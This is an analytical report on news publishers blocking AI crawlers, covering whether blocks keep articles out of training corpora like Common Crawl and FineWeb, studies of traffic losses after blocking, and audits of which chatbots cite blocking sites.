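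Cloudflare sells protection against bots and had introduced new controls for AI crawlers about a month earlier, so the accusation also helped advertise its products. But its test was favourable to ChatGPT, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attack on AI companies in general.

### Bay City News and network-level blocking

Bay City News, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area, turned to network-level blocking after bots ignored its requests to stay out. In *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, Nakashima (2026) reported in November that the outlet had found a way to block them. This is one newsroom's account of its own site, but Cloudflare's investigation also suggests that such blocks can work. Corral and colleagues found that when Cloudflare successfully blocked Perplexity's undeclared crawler, Perplexity drew on other websites and gave less specific answers.

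Many sites already relied on network-level blocks in 2024. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites that October, first under an ordinary browser's name and then under two Anthropic names. At least 1,433 sites (14%) blocked visits under the Anthropic names, and only 35 of them also restricted those names explicitly in robots.txt.

A small newsroom that buys this protection may not know which bots it blocks. Cloudflare didn't publish the list of bots that its "Block AI Bots" setting stopped, so Liu and colleagues identified them by sending requests to their own site under hundreds of names. The setting blocked 17 AI bots but let through Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. Network-level blocking also can't replace a control name such as Google-Extended, because a site that wants to stay in Google Search has to let Googlebot in. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using both robots.txt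 and network-level blocking.

Cloudflare has since made this harder by changing its controls. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that from 15 September it would block training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with ads, for domains new to its service. It said it would also block crawlers that serve both search and training if a customer had chosen to block training, and named Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot as examples. A publisher that blocks training through Cloudflare therefore needs to check that it hasn't also blocked search engines. Existing customers could opt out before the change took effect.

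## Whether blocking keeps news out of training data

Blocking training crawlers limits only what the companies that obey can take from a news site from then on. They can still use older copies or get the articles in several other ways, so server logs can show that GPTBot stayed away from a newspaper's site, but not whether OpenAI trained a model on the newspaper's articles.

### Copies collected before the block

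Developers assemble training datasets largely from web pages that someone saved months or years earlier. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind three large public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each dataset, about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and added a random sample of 10,000 sites that appear in all three. Using the Internet Archive's monthly copies from January 2016 to April 2024, they checked whether each site's robots.txt file disallowed crawlers from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

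They measured text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and counted a token as restricted if its site fully refused at least one of those organisations. Among the biggest sources, the restricted share of tokens from news sites rose from 3% to nearly 45% in the year to April 2024. Across all sites in the three corpora, the restricted share rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%.

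The restrictions did not remove any of this text from the corpora, and a developer that already has a copy of C4 can keep training on it. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and the newest pages in RefinedWeb and Dolma date from February and June 2023, all before OpenAI released GPTBot. The 45% is therefore an estimate of how much news a developer would lose by following every site's current restrictions.

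Later corpora have the same problem. In 2024, the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text selected for its educational quality. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti sampled its pages and found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had since closed to Common Crawl's bot.

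Blocking late still helps a newspaper, because newspapers publish new articles every day. A publisher that blocked GPTBot in September 2023 could not take back articles that had already been collected, but it has kept everything it published since then from OpenAI's training crawler.

### Common Crawl's archive

FineWeb-Edu and all three corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited derive from Common Crawl's archive, which holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot, OpenAI can still get its articles from that archive. In April 2024, among the biggest sources in C4, sites supplying 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but sites supplying only 13.3% blocked Common Crawl's. The biggest news sites have since started blocking Common Crawl too, and in BuzzStream's count more of them block CCBot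 than GPTBot.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it. But Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that Common Crawl applies a site's rules only when it crawls the site. A new rule therefore has no effect on pages already in the archive.

Some publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete those pages. The New York Times asked in July 2023, but Alex Reisner of The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that many of its articles were still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a blog post about the investigation, quotes Reisner's charge that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers". Reisner also found millions of paywalled articles in the archive and named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among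 the companies that had trained models on the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to anyone and wrote that CCBot honours robots.txt, doesn't log in to websites and doesn't go "behind paywalls". His description of the crawler is compatible with Reisner's finding, because many paywalls work inside the reader's browser. The server sends the whole article, and a script then hides it from people who haven't subscribed. A crawler that doesn't run the script receives the full text without having to evade anything.

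Skrenta largely confirmed the report's account of deletion in his reply. He said Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but they remain in the existing files. Developers who download those files directly can therefore still get the articles, even if a search finds "no captures". The Times seems to have understood something different, since its spokesperson said in 2025 that Common Crawl had deleted most of the newspaper's content.

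*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The letter demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting members' protected content and remove what it already held. Common Crawl publishes a registry of site owners that have opted out, including the BBC, The Guardian and Reuters. A single entry from the trade association News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites.

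A developer can respect a late objection by filtering the archive before training. OpenAI argued in its defence, in a court brief of October 2026, that it used Common Crawl data, applied a blocklist to filter out the domains of the publishers suing it, and did not bypass paywalls, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers say 10.8 million of their articles were taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

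### Copies on other sites and in licensed or purchased data

A newspaper's robots.txt file can't protect an article that another site has republished. Fan and colleagues measured how much this matters for The New York Times. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every document whose site disallowed the AI bots on their list as of January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They then searched the original and filtered versions for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a page from the Times's site.

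Such documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, so dropping every site that objected lowered the share by only about a quarter. The researchers read through the remaining matches and found that many were Times content republished elsewhere. News agencies presumably have even less control, since their business is supplying stories to other sites.

Some articles reach AI developers with the publisher's consent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Bild, The Washington Post, Le Monde and other sites with licensing agreements admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of its competitors. A site counted as blocking AI crawlers may therefore still be supplying OpenAI with training data, if its contract allows training.

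Brokers resell other articles that were scraped without consent. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, links this trade to bots that disguise themselves. A developer can buy scraped text from a broker while its own crawler follows the rules. How much of this text is used for training rather than live answers isn't public.

Articles could also enter training data through chatbot conversations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' chats, the training data could include an article that ChatGPT-User opened for a reader, even if the newspaper blocks GPTBot. They don't show that any company has done this.

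### Google's search crawler

Blocking Google-Extended limits only some of the ways Google's AI can use the pages that Googlebot collects. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search. He agreed that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training, as long as the AI was for use in search.

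A newspaper that blocks Google-Extended may keep its articles out of the general Gemini models but still help train the AI behind AI Overviews. The only sure way to prevent this is to block Googlebot too, and few publishers could do that without losing many readers. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites Cloudflare data in which Google supplies roughly 88% of websites' referral visitors.

This route differs from the others because the company has described it under oath, and because it affects nearly every publisher in the surveys.

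### What a model loses without the blocked pages

Fan and colleagues also tested whether a developer that respects robots.txt ends up with a worse model. They trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on 100 billion tokens each. The first used the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, and the second used the version without sites that block AI bots. For the third, they also removed every article from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, to simulate the whole industry opting out.

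| Test (score in %) | Full corpus | Blocking sites removed | News publishers removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general-knowledge and reasoning tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Questions about facts in New York Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The gap in general knowledge was close to zero, even with the news publishers excluded. The third model also did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to help most. Fan and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources made up for the missing news sites.

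The researchers did find a few differences. Models trained without the blocking sites were worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting statements altered to mislead them. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles may help with the second skill. When asked to continue a Times article from its opening, the model trained without those sites also reproduced slightly less of the original, and its longest match with the real text was about 8% shorter on average than the other model's. Respecting robots.txt therefore reduced copying a little, but it also reduced the model's knowledge of what the Times had reported.

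Medicine was the only specialist field with a consistent gap. Fan and colleagues measured it by taking a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from permitted sites and training it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public health and science. In a shorter training run, the same pages barely improved the scores. Adding blocked news pages did not improve scores on questions based on Reuters articles, which were 65.1% without the pages and 64.6% with them.

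These results are less reassuring for AI companies, and less discouraging for publishers, than they first appear. Models this small do so poorly on several of the tests that a loss of knowledge would barely show. All three models scored about 32% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. On a common-sense test with five possible answers per question, they scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be different for larger models. Their list of 1,158 publishers also leaves out much of the world's press.

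The experiment weakens one argument for blocking, that AI companies can't build good models without newspapers' archives. None of the models could look anything up, so the results don't affect IAB Tech Lab's argument that chatbots need today's pages to answer questions about today's news.

### Whether unreliable sites fill the gap

If reputable publishers withdraw their content and unreliable ones don't, future models could learn from a worse mix of sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues raised this worry about misinformation sites. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), two advocates of an open internet, make a broader argument in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. They write that the more valuable content is, the more likely its owner is to hold it back.

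Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect of blocking in training data. They fetched robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and took older copies from Common Crawl. For 3,668 news outlets, they added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. The rate was 58.0% for politically neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones.

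The researchers repeated the comparison with about 15,200 sites of all kinds. To see which party's supporters shared each site, they used an older study that had matched Twitter accounts to American voter records. Of the sites that both parties' supporters shared, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the sites popular mainly with one side. In September 2022, before the wave of AI blocking, the two groups had blocked CCBot at nearly equal rates, 2.6% and 3.0% respectively.

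The evidence so far is strong and agrees with Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' results, though both studies rely on the same ratings of news outlets. The evidence for the next step is weaker. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from highly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

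The paper reports the second change "without inferring causation". That caution is justified, because the comparison begins three years before most of the blocks and some of the shift may have nothing to do with AI. The size of the shift is also unclear. The rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is a relative increase of 12%, but elsewhere the paper gives increases of 28.8% for the partisan right and 18.6% for the partisan left, and its discussion gives 43.5% and 54.6% for a comparison of the periods before and after 2023. These figures can't all measure the same thing, though they all show a shift in the same direction.

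Other results suggest that the damage so far is limited. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that FineWeb's educational quality had improved slightly. The share of its text good enough for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since. When Fan and colleagues removed blocking sites from FineWeb-Edu, the mix of topics and formats hardly changed, except that it included less news and science and more personal blogs.

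Developers can also change the mix of sites they find. They already filter web text heavily, and they can leave out unreliable sites or license reliable ones. The worry is therefore most serious for small developers and academic researchers, who respect robots.txt but can't afford licences. The poorer performance on misleading statements in Fan and colleagues' experiment is a reason to take the worry seriously, but nobody has yet traced a bias in a commercial chatbot to newspapers' robots.txt files.

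### What outsiders cannot check

The leading AI companies don't publish their training data, so researchers study public corpora such as C4 and FineWeb. A company may filter these corpora, combine them with private data or not use them at all. Outsiders can't tell whether a company removed old copies of a newspaper's articles after the newspaper blocked the company's crawler, or whether it checked the newspaper's current rules before training a new model.

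Questioning a chatbot doesn't establish whether blocking kept a newspaper's articles out of the training data. A chatbot that can describe what the newspaper reported may have been trained on the newspaper's site, an archive, a republished copy or another outlet's account of the same events. If the chatbot has web search, its answer may come from a search instead.

Even publishers that can demand evidence in court have struggled to get an answer. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported in July that The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers had accused OpenAI of hiding evidence. A lawyer for the Daily News alleged that the company had misrepresented for two years whether it could search its training data for their content. The summary-judgment motions that followed in September are public, but much of what each side considers its best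 evidence is redacted.

A new technical standard may not help much with this. Chowdhury proposes that a bot sign a statement of its purpose and that the site keep a signed receipt for every page it delivers. The receipt would prove that the company running the bot had received an article, but Chowdhury acknowledges that it couldn't prove what the company did with the article.

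## What happened to traffic at newspapers that blocked

In the April 2026 version of their study, Zhao and Berman estimate that large news sites lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. They had estimated a 23% loss in an earlier version, from December 2025. Both estimates are larger than we would expect if chatbots send publishers almost no readers.

The study is by Hangcheng Zhao, who teaches marketing at Rutgers Business School, and Ron Berman, a professor at the Wharton School. Nobody appears to have replicated it or published a detailed critique, so the case for a traffic penalty depends on how well this one comparison was made.

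### How the comparison works

Traffic to a news site rises and falls with the news, so a drop after blocking isn't enough to show that blocking caused it. Zhao and Berman used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in traffic at sites that blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't. If a newspaper's visits fall by 10% after it blocks AI crawlers, while visits to the comparison sites fall by 3%, the estimated effect of blocking is a drop of seven percentage points.

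The sites started blocking at different times, so the authors used a "staggered" version of the method. They grouped the sites by the week they first blocked and compared each group with sites that had not yet blocked or never did. For example, a site that blocked in October could serve as a comparison for one that blocked in August. The overall estimate is an average across the groups.

The calculation uses the logarithm of visits, so that a 5% fall counts the same at CNN as at a much smaller site:

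effect = (change in log visits at blocking sites) − (change in log visits at comparison sites)

An effect of −0.074 means that visits were e^−0.074, or 0.929, times what they would otherwise have been, a fall of 7.1%.

The main sample is 30 large sites that an official industry classification lists as newspaper publishers. Only about eight belong to printed newspapers, such as The New York Times, The Guardian and the Daily Mail. The others include CNN, the BBC, ESPN, the games site IGN and the celebrity news site TMZ. Although the sample is small, the 30 sites received 69% of the visits to the top 500 news sites in one of the study's datasets.

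About three-quarters of the 30 sites blocked an AI crawler at some point. The researchers used archived robots.txt files to date each site's first block. Their main analysis runs from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. They stopped there because AI Overviews could have reduced traffic whether or not a site blocked crawlers.

### How large the loss was

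Zhao and Berman used three sources of traffic data. The analytics companies SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate worldwide visits to websites. Comscore records the desktop browsing of a panel of American households, so its figures exclude bot traffic. Zhao and Berman compared up to 12 weeks before each block with the six weeks after it.

| Traffic source | Estimated change in weekly visits | 95% confidence interval |
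|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (people only) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The three estimates are close together, but none is precise. Only SimilarWeb's interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The median site in the sample had about 3.59 million visits a day, so a 7.1% loss would be roughly 250,000 visits a day. Under SimilarWeb's interval, the true loss could be anywhere from 25,000 to 470,000 visits a day.

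It is also unclear how long the loss lasted. When Zhao and Berman extended the comparison to 24 weeks after blocking, the estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. Traffic may have recovered, or the estimates may only have become too noisy to tell.

The evidence that blocking reduces traffic is weaker for smaller publishers. According to PPC Land, the Semrush estimate of the change in visits was about −7% for the top 50 publishers. It was about −3% for those ranked 51 to 100, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, and positive for those ranked 101 to 500. A local newspaper therefore can't assume that blocking would reduce its visits.

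### Whether blocking caused it

Publishers chose when to block, and some may have done so because they were already losing readers. Zhao and Berman checked for this by looking at the weeks before each block. Traffic at the sites that were about to block followed the same trend as traffic at the comparison sites, so there was no sign of an earlier decline.

The method also assumes that traffic at the two groups would have continued to move in parallel if nobody had blocked. This assumption, known as parallel trends, can't be tested directly because nobody can observe a blocking site's traffic without the block. It is a demanding assumption here because many of the blocks came in early autumn 2023, just as the American football season was starting, and five of the 30 sites are sports sites. If sports sites were over-represented among those that hadn't yet blocked, the season would have raised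 the comparison group's traffic and made the blocking sites appear to lose readers. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the flat trends before the blocks don't rule it out.

Only six to eight of the 30 sites never blocked during the study, so a few unusual sites could affect the result. One of the 30 is Fox News, which was open to AI crawlers until November 2026. An American election campaign might well affect its audience differently from the BBC's. The blocking sites aren't all independent. News Corp owns the New York Post, MarketWatch and the US edition of The Sun, which made similar changes to their files.

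Zhao and Berman ran several checks that make some other explanations less likely:

- They repeated the analysis with made-up blocking dates in three different designs, with 50 random draws in each. The results centred on zero, and none showed a fall as large as the real one. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But random dates can't reproduce an event that happened to coincide with the real ones.
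- They looked for other changes to robots.txt made at the same time. Of 24 blocking publishers, 19 had changed only their rules for AI crawlers, and the other five had made minor additions or corrections. None had changed its rules for Google's or Microsoft's search crawlers, so a mistaken block on search engines doesn't explain the loss.
- They tried two other statistical methods. One was a simpler regression, and the other, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives most weight to the comparison sites whose earlier traffic best matched that of the blocking sites. Both gave negative estimates with all three traffic sources.

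The traffic figures are also uncertain because SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate visits from samples and models rather than from publishers' server logs. Their totals may also include bots, so blocking bots could reduce them even if every reader stayed. The Comscore panel best addresses this problem, and its estimate is almost the same size as the other two. But it leaves out phones and readers outside the US, and its interval includes zero. There is reasonable evidence that measured traffic fell, but only suggestive evidence that human visits did.

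Using three sources guards against an error in any one of them but not against a bad comparison, because all three cover the same sites over the same weeks. If the football season or an election distorted the SimilarWeb result, it would have distorted the others too.

### How a block could cost readers

Chatbots sent publishers too few visitors before May 2024 for lost links to explain a 7% fall in traffic. Zhao and Berman acknowledge this and think reduced brand exposure is a more likely cause. They suggest that a chatbot that can't access a newspaper stops mentioning it, so people see competitors' names instead and fewer of them later think to visit the newspaper's site.

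In support, they point out that direct visits to publishers' sites were falling before May 2024 while visits from search engines held steady, as would happen if publishers lost brand recognition. But they date the drop in traffic to January 2023, months before OpenAI released GPTBot and publishers began to block it, so blocking didn't start the decline.

The speed of the effect is also hard to explain. Blocking a training crawler affects only models trained later, so it could hardly have removed a newspaper from ChatGPT's answers within six weeks. Blocking ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages while a user waits, could work that quickly. But it seems unlikely that enough people in 2023 were discovering or remembering news brands through live chatbot answers, and then visiting the sites without clicking a link, to reduce a site's visits by 7% when it blocked ChatGPT-User.

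If the brand explanation is right, the method may overstate the damage from blocking. Readers who no longer see one newspaper's name may go to a competitor that hasn't blocked. If that competitor is also a comparison site, the method counts those readers twice, as a loss for one site and a gain for the other. If readers do switch this way, a publisher would lose less when its rivals block too.

### Why the estimate fell from 23% to 7%

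The first version of the study, titled *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, reported that blocking reduced monthly visits by 23.1% in SimilarWeb's data and 13.9% in Comscore's. PPC Land reported the larger figure in January 2026 and wrote in its headline that blocking had "backfired".

In the revision, Zhao and Berman measured visits by week instead of by month and looked at only the first six weeks after a block. They ended the main analysis in May 2024, whereas the SimilarWeb data in the first version ran to July 2025. They also added Semrush data and expanded the comparison group, which had included only sites that blocked later, to include sites that never blocked.

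PPC Land attributes the difference to the new measurement windows and methods. The shorter period probably matters a great deal, because a long comparison risks mixing the effect of blocking with other declines in traffic. The first version reported one such decline, with traffic to news sites falling by about 13% relative to shopping sites after August 2024. Limiting the comparison group to sites that would eventually block is also a problem over a long period, because the group shrinks as more of those sites start blocking.

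Another result in the first version suggests that the original method was measuring more than the effect of blocking. For mid-sized publishers, ranked roughly 34th to 164th, it implied that blocking increased human visits by 60%, and the estimate was highly significant. It is very hard to believe that blocking crawlers in robots.txt could raise readership that much. The revised estimates are more plausible, but they should be treated as provisional because improving the method shrank the result by two-thirds. The 23% figure is out of date and shouldn't be quoted as the study's finding.

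### What chatbots send publishers now

Chatbots still send news sites a tiny share of their visits. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, reported that generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of traffic to the 50 biggest news sites in the US in July 2026, while search supplied 30% of referrals. AI's share at The New York Times had doubled in a year, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%. For the median site in Zhao and Berman's sample, 0.4% would be about 14,000 visits a day, compared with an estimated loss of 250,000. Losing every visit that chatbots now send would therefore explain only about one-eighteenth of a 7% fall.

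Only two of the 50 sites, Reuters (1.7%) and The Hill (1.1%), got more than 1% of their traffic from AI. Reuters allows ChatGPT's fetcher, but The Hill blocked all 11 bots in BuzzStream's count. Unless The Hill has since changed its policy, a site can evidently block the bots and still get a larger share of its traffic from chatbots than nearly all its competitors.

Other measurements also show that chatbots send websites little traffic. Chartbeat, which supplies publishers with audience data, reports in *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) that under 1% of pageviews across its network come from chatbots, even though pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year. *Explaining AI referral traffic* (Rijo, 2026) cites a finding by the search-marketing firm Ahrefs that ChatGPT sends 0.21% of visits to websites of all kinds, while Google sends nearly 40%.

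Growth in chatbot traffic doesn't necessarily help newsrooms. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, reported that the number of visits ChatGPT sends to websites rose by 157% on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began putting more links to companies' homepages inside its answers. The share going to brand homepages rose from about 25% to 60%. For every 100 visits before the change, 75 went to other pages, including news articles. Afterwards, about 103 out of 257 did, an increase of 37%. Tobitt's 0.4% figure dates from after the change.

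A licence doesn't seem to protect publishers from this either. Digiday reported, citing TollBit's data for late 2025, that click-through rates from AI apps to websites had fallen even for publishers with licensing deals.

Publishers have lost far more traffic from other causes. Tobitt found that monthly visits to the 50 biggest US sites fell by 37%, from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026, and that visits from search fell by 42%. July 2024 was a peak in an election year, which exaggerates the decline. Pageviews across Chartbeat's network, which covers publishers in more than 70 countries, fell by only about 6% between 2024 and 2025, though pageviews from Google Search fell by 34% in the year to December 2025. Blocking AI crawlers can't explain much of these losses, since almost all publishers still allow Googlebot.

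### Whether the result applies in 2026

Blocking could reduce a newspaper's traffic more now than it did in 2023. Many more people use chatbots, and a newspaper that blocks OAI-SearchBot gives up its place in ChatGPT's search answers. That is a more direct loss than most publishers in the study faced. Zhao and Berman note that their study period came before AI search products were widely adopted.

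There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. Most large news sites now block some AI crawlers, so a newspaper that joins them gives its rivals less of an advantage. Publishers can also block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. The study can't show how that combination affects traffic, because it counted a site as blocking from its first rule against an AI crawler, regardless of the crawler's purpose.

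For these reasons, 7% is a poor forecast for a publisher deciding today whether to block. Still, the study gives large publishers reason to watch their traffic closely after a block. Zhao and Berman also acknowledge that some publishers may accept a short-term loss in return for a stronger position in licensing talks.

The sites that removed their blocks in 2024 could provide a better test, because if blocking had reduced their traffic, at least some of it should have returned. But in the first version of the study, Zhao and Berman dropped those sites' data from the point when they removed their blocks.

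## Whether blocked sites still appear in chatbot answers

Zhao and Berman suggested that newspapers lose visits because chatbots stop mentioning them once they block AI crawlers. Several researchers and companies have asked AI products questions and recorded which sites the answers cite. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rarely or never cite some of the biggest news sites that block them, but Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and xAI's Grok cite those sites often.

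### BuzzStream's citation study

BuzzStream reached a different conclusion in a study that PPC Land (2026) dates to 19 March. Vince Nero compared the robots.txt files of the top 50 news sites with 4 million citations collected by Citation Labs. The citations came from putting 3,600 prompts about ten industries to ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

| Bot blocked | Blocking sites that still appeared in citations, according to Nero | Share of citations from sites blocking the bot |
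|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| OAI-SearchBot | 82.4% | 69.9% |
| GPTBot | 88.2% | 95.4% |
| Google-Extended | 92.3% | 95.4% |

Nero concluded that blocking doesn't prevent citations and that robots.txt doesn't work. His figures can't support either conclusion.

Nero describes the first column of percentages as shares of blocking sites, but they may be shares of cited sites that block each bot, as his own summary table labels them. The arithmetic suggests that the table is right. With no more than 50 sites, the three percentages for OpenAI's bots are possible only if each is a share of 17 or 34 sites. One list of 17 cited sites, of which 12, 14 and 15 block the three bots, would produce all of them. If the figures were shares of blocking sites, each should be based on a different number of sites, because many more sites block GPTBot than ChatGPT-User. The study therefore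 probably doesn't show how many blocking sites went uncited.

Nero also seems to count a site as cited if it appears anywhere in the data. A site that blocks every OpenAI bot would count if Google's AI Overviews cited it once. His main example, CNBC, blocks all three OpenAI bots and appears 1,298 times, but he doesn't say which products cited it. Yahoo blocks Google-Extended and has almost 30,000 citations, but that block doesn't apply to AI Overviews or AI Mode.

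The last column is more useful, because Nero says the figures for OpenAI's bots cover only ChatGPT's citations. But the counts behind it imply a total of only about 5,600 citations. The rows for Google-Extended and GPTBot have the same count, 5,362, which looks like a copying error. Nero also doesn't separate out licensed publishers, although several of them blocked OpenAI's bots in his January data.

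This study gives no citation rate for sites that don't block, so nobody can use it to calculate the correlation between blocking and citation, which PPC Land calls "extremely weak". Even with that rate, popularity would complicate the comparison. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites block GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. If chatbots also prefer well-known sites, a popular site could lose many citations by blocking and still be cited more than a small site that allows every bot.

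### Products that leave blocked sites out

The best evidence that blocking can keep a site out of chatbot answers comes from Google's products. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini in December 2025 and recorded the sources in the ordinary search results, the AI Overviews and Gemini's answers. Twenty-one popular publishers, including the BBC, The New York Times, CNN and Reuters, each appeared in both the search results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, and Gemini never cited any of them.

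Google clearly had these publishers' pages in its index, and the questions were the same, so Google-Extended is the obvious explanation. The researchers noticed the missing sites before checking their robots.txt files, which could exaggerate the pattern. But after allowing for popularity and subject, they also found that Gemini was significantly less likely than ordinary search to use sites that block Google-Extended across all the sources they collected.

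The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found a similar split in its report *AI's got news for you*. In October and November 2025, it put 100 news queries to four AI products and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, which blocks OpenAI's and Google's AI bots. The BBC appeared in 52.5% of the 61 AI Overviews that Google produced and in 36% of Perplexity's answers. In a statement quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" to stay out of ChatGPT's responses.

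The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, more than any other outlet. The deal may have helped, but it can't explain why The Guardian also led in Gemini, where it appeared in 53% of answers. The newspaper allowed live-answer bots in BuzzStream's January count, so IPPR's audit can't separate the effect of the licence from that of open access. BuzzStream also listed The Guardian as blocking training bots, a group that includes Google-Extended. If the newspaper did block Google-Extended, Gemini should not have cited its articles.

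Allowing AI crawlers doesn't guarantee that a site will appear in chatbot answers. GB News allowed all 11 bots in BuzzStream's count and appeared in 3% of ChatGPT's answers, while The Telegraph blocked all 11 and appeared in 4%. With only 100 queries, the one-point gap is not meaningful, but blocking evidently doesn't explain GB News's low share. IPPR warns in its report that sources "can change overnight", according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*.

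A much larger collection of citations shows the same pattern for The New York Times. In *The New Readers*, ElBermawy (2026) analysed 31 million citations for Goodie, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. The Times blocks all 13 AI bots that Goodie considers major.

| Product | Citations of The New York Times, October 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 |
| Claude | 1 |
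| Copilot | 971 |
| Meta AI | 1,755 |
| AI Mode | 2,527 |
| DeepSeek | 4,214 |
| Perplexity | 4,303 |
| AI Overviews | 8,007 |
| Grok | 37,642 |

The larger numbers are hard to compare because they depend on how many questions Goodie asked each product and on what topics. The zeros are more informative because ChatGPT and Gemini supplied about a quarter of all the news citations in Goodie's data, so chance is very unlikely to explain why neither cited the Times.

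### Products that cite blocked sites

AI Overviews rely on Googlebot, which the BBC and the Times both allow. Sites that block Google-Extended still appear in them, but somewhat less often. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, examined AI Overviews for searches where a site ranked in Google's top ten. The overviews cited sites that block Google-Extended 40% of the time, compared with 47% for sites that block no AI crawlers. Grossman and colleagues also found fewer citations for blocking sites. Neither study establishes the reason, and the two groups of sites may differ in other ways.

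On 31 August 2026, Google gave every site a setting that removes it from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google says the setting doesn't affect a site's ranking in ordinary results. Before that, a publisher could refuse AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search, as ElBermawy wrote in July. Very few sites seem to have used the setting. A week after the change, more than 99.5% of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites that Liu tracked were still being cited, and there was no sign by mid-November that large numbers had left later. Now that publishers can opt out, a citation in AI Overviews is not evidence that Google is overriding their wishes.

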